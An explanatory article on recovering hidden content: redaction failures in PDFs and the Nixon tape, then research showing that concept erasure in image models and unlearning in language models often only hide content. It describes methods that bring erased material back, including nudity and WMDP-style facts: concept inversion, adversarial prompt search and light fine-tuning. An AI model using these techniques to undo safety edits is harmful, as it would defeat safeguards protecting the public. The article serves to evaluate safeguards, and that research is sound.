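A PDF, the usual format for released documents, stores a page as a list of drawing instructions, such as which letters to place and where. Drawing a black rectangle over a name adds an instruction but does not delete the one that places the letters. The page looks redacted on screen and on paper, but a reader can still copy the covered text and paste it into another program.

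For years, lawyers and officials have released documents with the redacted text still in the file. Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois, did so in 2010 when he filed a motion to make President Obama testify at his criminal trial, according to *Data Redaction* (Dissent, 2010). Southwark Council in London made the same mistake in 2013 when it published its contract with the developer of a housing estate, according to *Predicting the text in redacted documents is close to reality* (Steadman, 2013). In 2017, a filing by the US Justice Department exposed testimony that British investigators had compelled. Nelson (2017), in *DOJ Attorneys Foul Up Redaction, Jeopardizing Case*, thought this might cause the American prosecution to fail. The department blamed a "technical error in the electronic redaction process".

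The same thing happened with the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. A law of November 2025 required the Justice Department to release its records on him, and on 19 December the department told Congress that it was producing hundreds of thousands of pages. Within days, people on social media were copying text from under the redaction bars. The Washington Times (2025) traced one readable document to a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate. The covered line was an allegation that the defendants had paid large sums to witnesses, including their legal fees. Washington Examiner reporters also uncovered redacted text when they tried copying it (*DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*).

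The largest count comes from *Story Beyond the Eye* (2023), for which Bland, Iyer and Levchenko searched an archive of about 10 million US court documents. They found 710 in which the covered text was still present. That text came to about 140,000 words and included 6,541 names. These figures don't give a failure rate, because many documents in the archive had no redactions. They also tested 11 redaction programs and found that two left the text in the file. The makers of both programs have since fixed them.

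According to *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures*, an office can catch most of these failures by trying to copy the redacted text before releasing the document. If it misses one, a reader can recover the exact words without guessing.

### The width of a missing word

Even when the software deletes the text, the gap stays as wide as the missing words, and in most fonts an "m" is wider than an "i". David Naccache, a cryptographer, and Claire Whelan, a graduate student in Dublin, used these differences in width in 2004 to read a redacted word in an intelligence memo to President George W. Bush. The White House had just released the memo for the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to one sentence, an operative had told "an [redacted] service" that Osama bin Laden was planning an attack in the United States.

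*Illuminating Blacked-Out Words* (Markoff, 2004) describes how researchers narrowed down the candidates for a blacked-out word. They first straightened the page, which had been copied at an angle of about half a degree. They then identified the font as Arial, measured the gap in pixels and calculated how wide each word in a dictionary would be in that font. They rejected every word more than three pixels too long or too short, which left 1,530 words.

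A grammar program cut these to 346, and a quick human reading then left seven: Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial. *US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo* (Butler, 2004) describes this sequence, but Markoff credits the software with the whole reduction to seven. Naccache and Whelan chose "Egyptian" because Uganda and Ukraine were less likely to have had such information. English usage supports this choice, since "Ugandan" and "Ukrainian" begin with a "y" sound and would normally follow "a", not "an". But the width of the gap could not distinguish "Egyptian" from the other six words, so the choice remained a well-supported guess.

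They used the same method on a Defense Department memo and concluded that South Korea had probably helped Iraq adapt civilian helicopters for military use. Naccache accepted that the method works reasonably well only on single words. When more than two or three consecutive words are redacted, too many combinations fit, and he called whole paragraphs "impossible to tackle".

A year later, *Information leakage through document redaction* (Lopresti and Spitz, 2005) described a manual method for matching letters to a gap in a scanned page. Bland and colleagues point out that some differences in letter position are smaller than a pixel, so a person measuring by hand can easily get them wrong. They also object that Lopresti and Spitz assumed the widths on the scanned page matched those listed in the font file. The widths may differ, and a small error can rule out the right word.

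### Counting the candidates in bits

The strength of each clue can be measured in bits. A clue that halves the number of candidates is worth one bit, and a clue that reduces $N$ equally likely candidates to $n$ is worth $\log_2(N/n)$ bits.

Suppose a bar covers one of 10,000 names, and a reader can distinguish 100 different widths. If the names are spread evenly over the widths, 100 of them match the bar's width. If the sentence later calls the person "she", and only ten of those 100 are women's names, ten candidates remain.

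| Step | Names left | Bits gained | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clue | 10,000 | – | 13.3 |
| Width of the gap | 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Grammar | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The reader has three quarters of the information needed to identify the name, but a random guess among the ten candidates would still be wrong 90% of the time.

Many real names have middling widths and few are very short or very long, so a typical name shares its width with more names than this calculation suggests. Bland and colleagues did a similar exercise with 235,560 names and found 2,017 different widths, which can supply at most 11 bits of information about a name. When they rounded the widths to what a scan at 300 dots per inch can distinguish, only 252 remained, which can supply at most 8 bits. On average, about 935 names shared each of these widths.

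The calculation also assumes that the right name is on the list. If it isn't, the clues may still leave ten names, all of them wrong.

Naccache and Whelan's width measurement left 1,530 candidate words, so identifying the right one required another 10.6 bits of information. By Butler's account, the grammar program supplied 2.1 of these bits, human reading that cut the list to seven words supplied 5.6, and the choice of "Egyptian" from those seven supplied the other 2.8. So after the width measurement, most of the narrowing came from human judgement about what the memo was likely to say.

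### Letter positions in PDF files

Microsoft Word can leave further clues outside the bar. Word's letter widths differ slightly from those of the font in the PDF. When a user saves a document as a PDF, Word adds up the differences along each line and shifts a letter to compensate whenever the total grows too large. The positions of the visible letters after a bar can therefore depend on the letters underneath it, much as a model's remaining weights might carry traces of an edit. Many redaction programs delete the covered text but keep these shifts.

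Bland and colleagues spent several months working out Word's rules. They then wrote a program that takes a list of possible names and checks which would have produced exactly the positions in the redacted file. To measure the leak, they placed names in sentences from New York Times articles, redacted them and recorded what the positions still revealed. Their list of 151,671 American surnames amounts to 17.2 bits if every surname is equally likely. In Courier, where all letters have the same width, the gap gave away only the number of letters, worth 2.9 bits. The results for two other fonts at 10-point size were:

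| Font and clue | Bits leaked | Correct guesses, surnames equally likely | Correct guesses, using how common each surname is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, width only | 8.2 | under 1% | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 12.4 | 11% | 59% |
| Calibri, width only | 12.7 | 6% | 66% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 14.8 | 33% | 81% |

Much of the success comes from knowing which surnames are common. This works well on average, but people with rare surnames are harder to identify than people with names like Smith.

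Results on real documents were weaker. The researchers tested 711 redacted names in files released under the US Freedom of Information Act. For 382 of them, no name on the list fitted. The rest had a median of 494 matches, and only three had a single match. The researchers estimated that in about 17% of cases the program returned matches although the true name was not on the list. The method did better on nine redacted words for nationalities in a collection of national security documents. The list for these had only 509 entries, and five of the nine words had a single match.

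Bland and colleagues checked their program on court files that still had text under the bars, so the right answers were known. They deleted the exposed names that were on their list and ran the program, and the true name was always among the matches. They describe two cases in detail, one with 24 matches and the other with 210. In both, a reader who picked the most common name would have been wrong. They conclude that the method rules out candidates but does not determine what was under the bar.

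The method does not work on some redactions. In a sample of 100, 17 covered numbers, whose digits nearly always have equal widths, and 26 covered phrases too long to test. For names, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advises offices to replace them with meaningless letters in the original document before making the PDF. Bland and colleagues think this is probably the only perfectly secure way to redact them, because the positions of letters in the PDF then depend on the meaningless letters.

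### Two releases of one document

Government agencies often release the same document more than once, and different officials may black out different parts. A reader who compares the copies can read anything left visible in either one. A second copy that shows the missing words is much better evidence than a guess based on the width of the redaction or the grammar of the sentence.

The historian Matthew Connelly and his colleagues at Columbia University set out to do this on a large scale with the Declassification Engine. One of its tools, the Redaction Archive, looks for "another version of the same document where the redaction is removed", Connelly told the journalism institute Poynter. The project compared two texts of a Truman administration document dated 12 April 1950 to uncover its redactions. By September 2025, Connelly's group, the History Lab (2025), had put more than 5 million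 declassified documents into a searchable archive.

Sometimes the newer copy of a document makes the older one unnecessary. The NSA released its internal history of codebreaking mathematics in 2019 and again in 2025. The security writer Bruce Schneier found that the second version had slightly fewer redactions and hid nothing that was readable in the first (Schneier, 2025, *The NSA’s “Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)”*). Someone who only wants the text can therefore read the 2025 copy, though comparing the two shows what the agency no longer considered secret. The older copies of the Epstein files are more useful, because the Justice Department both removed and added redactions on at least 16 documents it had already released, according to beSpacific's *The Epstein Files Trump’s DOJ Didn’t Mean to Show You*. Anyone who had saved the first versions could still read the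 text under the added redactions.

The main difficulty in a large collection is finding the matching pages. The New York Times faced this when the Justice Department released about three million more pages on 30 January 2026. In *Epstein Files Engine*, Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for removing duplicates so that reporters could concentrate on new material. It makes one numerical summary of each page's text and another of its appearance, then looks for the page whose two summaries are most similar. From a sample of 400 pairs, weighted to represent the whole release, they estimate that the tool caught 86% of true duplicates, but that only 28% of the pairs it flagged were exact duplicates. Some of the others were the same page with different redactions, which is the kind of match someone comparing releases would want. A page that is readable in one release and almost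 entirely black in the other is probably harder to match, because the two versions share little text and look different.

### What language models add

Connelly also hoped to "compare different documents on the same subject to guess" what a redaction covered when no unredacted copy existed. His team's early programs looked for statistical associations between redactions and the surrounding text. A modern language model can go further by suggesting words for a gap and ranking them by how well they fit the context.

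In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) masked names, places and other identifying details in Wikipedia biographies, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and synthetic medical notes, then tested whether a system could recover them. For each gap, a search program fetched passages that might help from a collection of background documents, and a language model used them to propose the missing words. The system recovered up to 80% of the masked items and did better with more background material.

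The experiment behind that figure had four levels of background knowledge, and the highest included the original, unmasked document. At that level, the search program could fetch the answer for the model to copy. For the court judgments, the documents it fetched contained 64.5% of the masked items when it searched only general material, and 100% when it could also search the judgments themselves. Even the general material included three articles about each test case, which the researchers had generated with a language model. A high score can therefore reflect both how well the model guesses and how much of the answer was available elsewhere.

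A model will produce fluent text even when the answer isn't available. In *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text*, Gusain and Leith (2023) use this to measure how well a redaction protects its content. They use a model to generate many complete, grammatical versions of a redacted text that keep the visible words, then estimate how many different versions there are and how much they vary. When many versions fit, a fluent guess is no better evidence of the original wording than an editor's conjecture.

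A better language model helps only if the context favours one answer. If ten women's names fit the gap and nothing in the document distinguishes the women, a better model cannot supply the 3.3 bits of information needed to choose between them. Passing a grammar check adds little support for the model's top guess, because both rely on the same visible words. A match with the width of the gap is better evidence, provided that nobody used the width to choose the guess.

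Bland tried language models on the group's own redactions. In a comment under Schneier's *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024), he compared the model to an automated web search that makes some guesses more likely than others. The model sometimes led the researchers to public information that confirmed a match they had found by width. He also warned that a prompt's wording can introduce confirmation bias, since a user who already suspects someone may lead the model to the same name.

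People with inside knowledge make the same kind of mistake. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who litigates over government records, says his clients can sometimes work out what a bar covers because they took part in the conversation, but he advises against speculating. *How and Why Are Documents Redacted* quotes his example of a document about the D.B. Cooper hijacking that he and others had wrongly thought was about a particular dead person.

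### The gap in the Nixon tape

Part of one White House recording has remained unrecovered for more than fifty years. On 20 June 1972, three days after the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, President Richard Nixon discussed the break-in with his chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman. Nixon's recording system taped the meeting, but 18½ minutes of the tape contain no intelligible speech. Investigators discovered the gap in late 1973 and concluded that someone had erased the conversation and recorded over it, as Nextgov's *Another go at Nixon tapes* (2000) recounts.

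Erasing a magnetic tape can leave traces of the recording. In 2000 the audio expert Steven St. Croix told a committee of the US National Archives that scanning the magnetic material in great detail might make it possible to reconstruct the erased conversation. Before risking the original tape, the Archives decided to test the idea on tapes whose content it knew.

National Archives staff recorded the test tapes on a Sony machine from the Nixon White House, then erased them on the Uher recorder belonging to Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods. Experts had identified the Uher in 1974 as the machine that made the gap in the Watergate tape. Five individuals or companies tried to recover the sound, according to the Archives' *Archivist Accepts Watergate Tape Panel Recommendations* (2003). The first tape, sent out in February 2002, held test tones and speech recorded as clearly as possible. The participants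 identified some of the tones but none of the speech. For the second tape, the Archives used blank tape confiscated from the Nixon White House and matched the speed and sound quality of the original. Nobody recovered any intelligible sound from it.

The Archives had planned three tests but stopped after two. Its staff knew what was on the test tapes, so they could tell a real recovery from a plausible invention, which would have been very difficult with the original. The failures are good evidence that the methods of 2002 could not recover speech erased on that machine. As with Fersen's unread letters, they do not prove that nothing remains, and participants could still identify some of the tones on the first tape after it was erased. The Archives kept the original so that others could try again.

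Haldeman's handwritten notes from the meeting indicate that he and Nixon talked about the arrests at the Watergate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon testimony sheds little light on missing tape mystery*. Historians therefore know one subject of the erased conversation, but not what Nixon said about it. The Archives later had experts examine the two surviving pages of the notes.

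## The case that edits only hide content in image models

Researchers who test edited image models, like the National Archives staff with their test tapes, know what they are trying to recover, and they usually have the base model for comparison. They have succeeded far more often than the Archives staff, and many have concluded that most concept erasure only breaks the link between a word and a picture. On this view, an edit that erases churches changes the model's response to the word "church", but the layers that draw churches still work, and another input can activate them.

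Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LURE*, describe this in terms of the path from random noise to a finished picture. They argue that most methods block particular paths to a concept and leave the model's internal space of pictures intact, because changes to that space could damage concepts that the developer wants to keep. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, express the same gap as a condition. Let $X$ be the set of pictures that show the concept and $C$ the set of prompts that the developer targets. The edit aims for

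$$p_\theta(x \in X \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

This condition doesn't constrain the model's output for prompts outside $C$, or after a small change to the weights $\theta$. That doesn't mean some other prompt will bring the concept back, so the case depends on experiments.

### A learned word for an erased concept

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion, all from that year. Five of them, including ESD and UCE, change the model's weights. The other two leave the weights unchanged and steer each picture away from the concept during generation. Developers had mostly checked their edits with the concept's name and similar prompts, so Pham and colleagues suspected that the methods were filtering inputs and leaving the concept in the model.

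A test called concept inversion adapts textual inversion, a technique normally used to teach an image model a new word, such as a name for the user's cat. The tester adds a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and collects a few example pictures. A program then adjusts the word's vector until the model, given the word, predicts the noise added to those pictures well. The model's weights stay fixed. If the pictures show churches, the resulting vector makes the edited model draw churches, although nobody could type that vector as ordinary text.

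Pham and colleagues tried this on ten kinds of object. With the object's name in the prompt, a classifier recognised the object in 9.9% of images, averaged over the seven methods. With the learned word, it did so in 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the base model. For the five methods that change the weights, the average rose from 3.5% to 50.0%. Recovery was especially strong for churches after UCE, rising from 10.0% to 82.2%, slightly above the base model's 79.6%. For artistic styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how closely generated pictures matched an artist's real work, and the average rating rose from 1.3 to 3.7.

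These averages include some erased objects that the learned words did not bring back at all. After an edit with a method called Forget-Me-Not, the words produced no recognisable churches or English springer spaniels, although they produced petrol pumps in 80.4% of images. For each of the seven methods, the learned words brought back at least some erased objects.

The example pictures might have supplied some of the recovered content. But Pham and colleagues found that textual inversion works much worse for things that were rare or absent in a model's training data, which suggests that the method relies heavily on what the model already contains. The tester also has to know which concept to look for. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) addresses the separate problem of identifying an erased concept.

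### How an input can undo an edit

A small calculation shows why a new input can defeat an edit like UCE's. Suppose that word vectors have only two dimensions and that a cross-attention layer multiplies them by the identity matrix, so they come out unchanged. Let "church" be $(1,0)$ and "tower" be $(0.6,0.8)$. The developer redirects "church" to the output $(0,1)$ and keeps the output for "tower" the same, so the edited matrix $W$ has to satisfy

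$$W\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Redirecting "church" makes the first column of $W$ equal to $(0,1)$. If the second column is $w$, keeping "tower" requires $0.6\,(0,1)+0.8\,w=(0.6,0.8)$, so $w=(0.75,0.25)$. UCE's least-squares formula gives the same matrix:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.75\\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

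The word "church" no longer produces $(1,0)$. But the determinant of $W$ is $-0.75$, and a matrix whose determinant isn't zero is invertible, so some input still leads to every possible output. For the old output $(1,0)$, that input $(x_1,x_2)$ has to satisfy $0.75\,x_2=1$ and $x_1+0.25\,x_2=0$, which gives $(-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{4}{3})$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.75\\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1/3\\ 4/3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

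The edit did not change the rest of the network, so when the later layers receive $(1,0)$ they draw a church as before.

Whether such an input exists depends on what the developer preserves. Suppose the model also had the word "building" at $(0,1)$, and the developer preserved that word instead of "tower". Both "church" and "building" would then produce $(0,1)$. The matrix would have rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and no input could produce $(1,0)$. A real edit that sends "Van Gogh" to "art" and preserves "art" loses one direction in the same way. But Stable Diffusion's word vectors have 768 dimensions, so many directions remain, and some of them may still produce Van Gogh's style.

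The example leaves out most of a real model. Stable Diffusion has many cross-attention layers, each with its own key and value matrices, and one input has to work reasonably well in all of them. The input also has to pass through the text encoder, which may be unable to produce the required vector. The vector $(-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{4}{3})$ is 37% longer than either original word vector, and a real network might handle such an unusual input badly. The calculation also doesn't apply to edits such as ESD-u, which change layers outside the cross-attention.

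One of its predictions turned out to be wrong. The original model leaves $(-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{4}{3})$ unchanged, so that input should not produce a church there. Yet Pham and colleagues found that words learned for Van Gogh's style in edited models also produced his style in the original Stable Diffusion. The search had probably found inputs that the edit barely affected, rather than inputs that exactly reversed it, but in either case the edited models could still paint in his style.

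### Testing for avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues, who included members of the teams behind ESD and concept inversion, later used a broader set of tests to find out which edits steer a model away from a concept and which destroy it. If an edit only steers the model away from churches, a different input or a half-finished image of a church should bring them back. If the edit has destroyed the concept, no probe should recover it, and a request for a church should produce a similar picture that the model is still likely to generate, though related concepts may also be damaged.

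They applied seven edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove ten objects and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Four of the edits were UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u and gradient ascent, the last applied here to images instead of text. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. RECE repeats UCE-style edits, each time removing another input that still produces the concept. STEREO also searches for such inputs and uses them in further training.

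The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives its accuracy on concepts the researchers had not erased, where higher is better.

| Edit | Object's name | Textual inversion | Adversarial prompt | Started by base model (10 of 50 steps) | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
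| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

With only the object's name in the prompt, all seven edits seem to work. But textual inversion brings the object back in 71.2% of images for UCE and only 0.6% for gradient ascent. The two versions of ESD have the same training target and do about the same damage to unrelated concepts, yet the object returned about twice as often after ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, as after ESD-u. One would expect this if ESD-x mostly cut the link between the object and its name.

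The adversarial-prompt probe, UnlearnDiffAtk, searches for a prompt rather than a freely chosen vector, and it usually recovers less than textual inversion. It recovered the object in 7.2% of RECE's images, compared with 58.2% for textual inversion. A developer who tested RECE only with adversarial prompts would have thought it about as robust as gradient ascent.

Two further probes give the edited model part of a picture. In one, the base model runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. STEREO's score rose from 3.2% after a 5-step start to 21.2% after a 10-step start, so its removal was less thorough than textual inversion had suggested. The base model may have drawn part of each recovered object, but it gave every edited model the same kind of start, so the gap between 62.1% for UCE and 3.2% for gradient ascent must come from the edits.

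The other probe is inpainting, in which the edited model fills a blank square in the middle of an existing picture. Recognition rates ranged from 61.7% to 69.1% across the seven edits, against 77.7% for the base model. These rates are weak evidence of what the models had kept, because the classifier was given the whole picture. The square covered only about a fifth of it, so the classifier could often recognise a church from the original part alone.

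They also scored the filled square alone with CLIP, a program that rates how well an image matches a description. The base model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. The task-vector model, which had resisted textual inversion, filled gaps in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* with recognisable imitations of the painting.

The noise probe uses neither example pictures nor the base model. It adds random noise after each denoising step, so that the picture can drift from the path the edit steers it along. For each prompt, the researchers made 24 versions and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the erased concept, which makes recovery more likely. For UCE, ordinary random sampling gave 16.9%, and the stronger noise added only five percentage points. But the probe sometimes brought back a church when textual inversion and the prompt search had both failed, including in models edited by gradient ascent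 and STEREO.

The researchers also tracked what replaced each concept as they strengthened the edit. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method usually settled on one consistent replacement, as one would expect if the concept had been destroyed. The two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures, similar to those the model makes without a prompt. This is weaker evidence than the recovery tests, because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement.

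The results for UCE and ESD-x fit the view that edits only hide content. Gradient ascent is the clearest exception, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was only about 52% for gradient ascent and STEREO, compared with 75% for UCE. Some of the two methods' resistance to recovery may come from general damage, because a model that draws many objects badly will also draw churches badly. It is also unclear how much damage to related concepts should count as a fault. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's.

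### Training an edit against recovery

Developers who accept this evidence have tried to strengthen erasure by attacking the model during the edit. The AdvUnlearn method searches for prompts that still produce the erased concept and trains the model to suppress the concept for those prompts too. STEREO and RECE also search for inputs that still produce it, then edit the model again.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on Van Gogh's style. The table gives the percentage of attempts that brought the style back. The final column gives FID, which measures how much a model's pictures of everyday scenes differ from real ones, so lower is better.

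| Model | Artist's name | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76 | 96 | 60 | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 8 | 14.5 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 40 | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 2 | 44 | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15.8 |

AdvUnlearn almost entirely stopped UnlearnDiffAtk but did little against concept inversion, which can use vectors that no prompt would produce. STEREO resisted both, but text-free inversion still brought the style back in 46% of attempts. RECE did worse than plain ESD here, though it had held up well against the same prompt search in Lu and colleagues' tests on objects, so a method's score on one concept is a poor guide to its score on another.

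The type of concept also seems to affect AdvUnlearn. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran UnlearnDiffAtk on models edited to remove nudity. The attack succeeded in 64.8% of cases against AdvUnlearn and 76.1% against ESD. The researchers attribute these results to edits that start from a single word when a subject has many near-synonyms. When they replaced AdvUnlearn's fixed target with one that the program keeps adjusting to represent the whole group of related words, the success rate fell to 5.6%. AdvUnlearn may have done so much better on Van Gogh's style because that style has fewer alternative names.

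The measured damage from stronger erasure depends on where researchers look for it. STEREO raised the FID only from 14.0 to 15.8, but in Lu and colleagues' tests it had one of the lowest scores on unrelated concepts. FID compares large collections of pictures and can miss damage to particular subjects. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, found that methods which preserve everyday scenes can still damage concepts closely related to the target, such as Will Smith when the developer erases Barack Obama. They think STEREO's search for surviving inputs is useful and trace the damage to the way it then changes the weights.

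Xiang and colleagues also proposed a method that doesn't search for prompts. They paired pictures in Van Gogh's style with realistic versions of the same scenes, then trained the model to turn a noisy copy of each Van Gogh-style picture into its realistic version, both with and without a prompt. The FID was 14.7. All seven attacks, including text-free inversion, failed to bring the style back, but none of them changed the model's weights. If other researchers get similar results, the claim that edits only hide content will apply to particular methods and not to editing in general. Such results would also support the diagnosis behind that claim, because this method directly trains how the model makes pictures.

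### Recovery by further training

Liu and Zhang trained edited models further in two ways and measured how well ten erased objects came back. One way reverses ESD's guidance, so that training strengthens the erased concept. The other, DreamBooth, trains the model on a few example pictures. The table gives average recognition rates in per cent, compared with 74.9% for the base model.

| Edit | Before further training | Reversed ESD | DreamBooth |
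|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Reversing ESD's own procedure restored the erased objects to slightly above their original level. Recovery after UCE was uneven. The classifier recognised tench, a kind of fish, in 68% of the base model's images, but in only 4.5% after recovery with reversed guidance and 29.5% with DreamBooth. UCE had left golf balls largely intact, at 68.5%, but DreamBooth reduced them to 15%. Liu and Zhang also report that recovering cassette players took less than seven minutes on one graphics card, but cassette players are a poor test because the classifier had recognised them in only 6.75% of the base model's images.

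Sun and colleagues restored several erased objects at once, using only three pictures of each. After UCE had removed English springer spaniels, their method raised the recognition rate from 0% to 92%. The method includes a checking program that accepts only pictures in which it detects the target. Without this check, the rate for the spaniel fell slightly, to 89.6%, but the rate for the tench fell from 69.6% to 36.2%.

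Neither team gave the same training to a control model that had never been trained on the objects. Their results therefore show that someone with the weights can restore the objects with little effort, but not how much the edited models had retained. The reversed-guidance result is harder to explain as learning from new pictures than the DreamBooth result, because reversed guidance amplifies a signal from a model's own predictions.

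Erased content can also come back in response to a prompt for something else. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), researchers erased cars from Stable Diffusion and then trained it further. When they asked for a photo of an airplane, the model produced a car. A user who trains an edited model further could therefore bring back erased content without meaning to.

### Newer image models

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Newer models such as FLUX use a different method, called flow matching. Training mixes a picture $z_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ in proportions set by a number $s$ between 0 and 1:

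$$z_s=(1-s)\,z_0+s\,\epsilon$$

The network learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon-z_0$, which points from the picture to the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows this direction backwards. FLUX also has no separate cross-attention layers. It combines the text and picture vectors and compares them all in the same attention layers.

Older attacks work poorly on FLUX, but this does not mean that its edits are more thorough. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the attacks' poor results mainly to FLUX's text encoder, which represents whole sentences more than single words. One older attack finds a direction for a concept by comparing pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they mention it. The words closest to that direction were related to the concept in Stable Diffusion's encoder, but in FLUX's they were unrelated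 words such as "matter" and "leader". Searching for a prompt is also slower in FLUX because its text representation is almost 18 times larger.

Jiang and colleagues found that existing edits to FLUX mainly reduce the image's attention to the erased word. They restored that attention with a little further training and brought back erased objects and styles, using an add-on of only 3.57 megabytes. Their method did much worse in later tests in *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). On FLUX models edited to remove nudity, it raised the average success rate across six erasure methods only from 7.6% to 11.4%.

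Tae and colleagues' own training method raised the same average to 50.5%, and raised the average on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 8.6% to 40.3%. The method measures how the base model's prediction changes when the prompt names a concept, then trains the edited model to reproduce that change. It works on both kinds of model because the predictions of both change in this way. Because the base model supplies the missing response, these results are weaker evidence that the edited model retained the concept than recovery from that model alone would be. They do show that the edits did not make the concept hard to restore.

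Developers have also begun designing erasure methods for flow-based models. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that its method resists adversarial prompts because it erases a concept's meaning instead of particular words. Tae and colleagues tested EraseAnything, an earlier method from the same line of work, and their training raised the success rate on FLUX from 10.2% to 52.6%. Resistance to prompts may therefore not extend to further training, though they did not test the newer version. It is also unclear how well the strongest edits for older models would work on flow-based models. *GEM* (2026) left STEREO out of its comparison because the method, or the available code for it, did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

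## The case that edits only hide content in language models

When an edited image model draws a church again, the tester's example pictures or the base model may have supplied part of it. Facts allow a cleaner test, because the year of one historical event gives no clue to the year of another. If an edited language model can no longer give either year, and training it on the first year brings back the second, then the second year was still in its weights.

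Most researchers who have tested unlearning conclude that it stops a model from stating content it still holds. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods published up to the middle of that year and distinguished three levels of success. Suppression changes only the model's answers, attenuation also weakens the content in its internal representations, and forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the content. They found that no family of methods in their review achieves forgetting and that the standard benchmarks can confirm only suppression. But an edited model can differ from a retrained one for reasons unrelated to the removed content, so not achieving forgetting does not prove that the content is still there.

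### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that looks for the content itself. It has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the base model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the edited model on a random four fifths of the facts.
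4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold these facts, the retraining should weaken that tendency, and the held-out facts should return too. If unlearning removed the facts, the model can only guess at the held-out ones.

The test is based on a strict definition of removal. Deeb and Roger take the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948 as an example. An edit has removed that date only if the edited weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. Let $\theta$ be the base model's weights, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $Y$ the true answer, treated as a random variable. The condition is then

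$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so accuracy on the held-out facts stands in for it.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. One set of facts covered the years of twentieth-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain in 1975. Two others came from exam questions in unrelated subjects and from the WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed. Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with four-option questions, because real removal shouldn't depend on the format. The edits were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent with a second term to protect other knowledge. For the main results, they allowed accuracy on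 other material to fall by at most 5%.

They reported the outcome as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the edited model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the base model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets of facts. The rate is a percentage of the base model's accuracy, not of the facts. A model that had lost every fact would still guess about a quarter of the answers correctly, so its recovery rate would be at least 25%.

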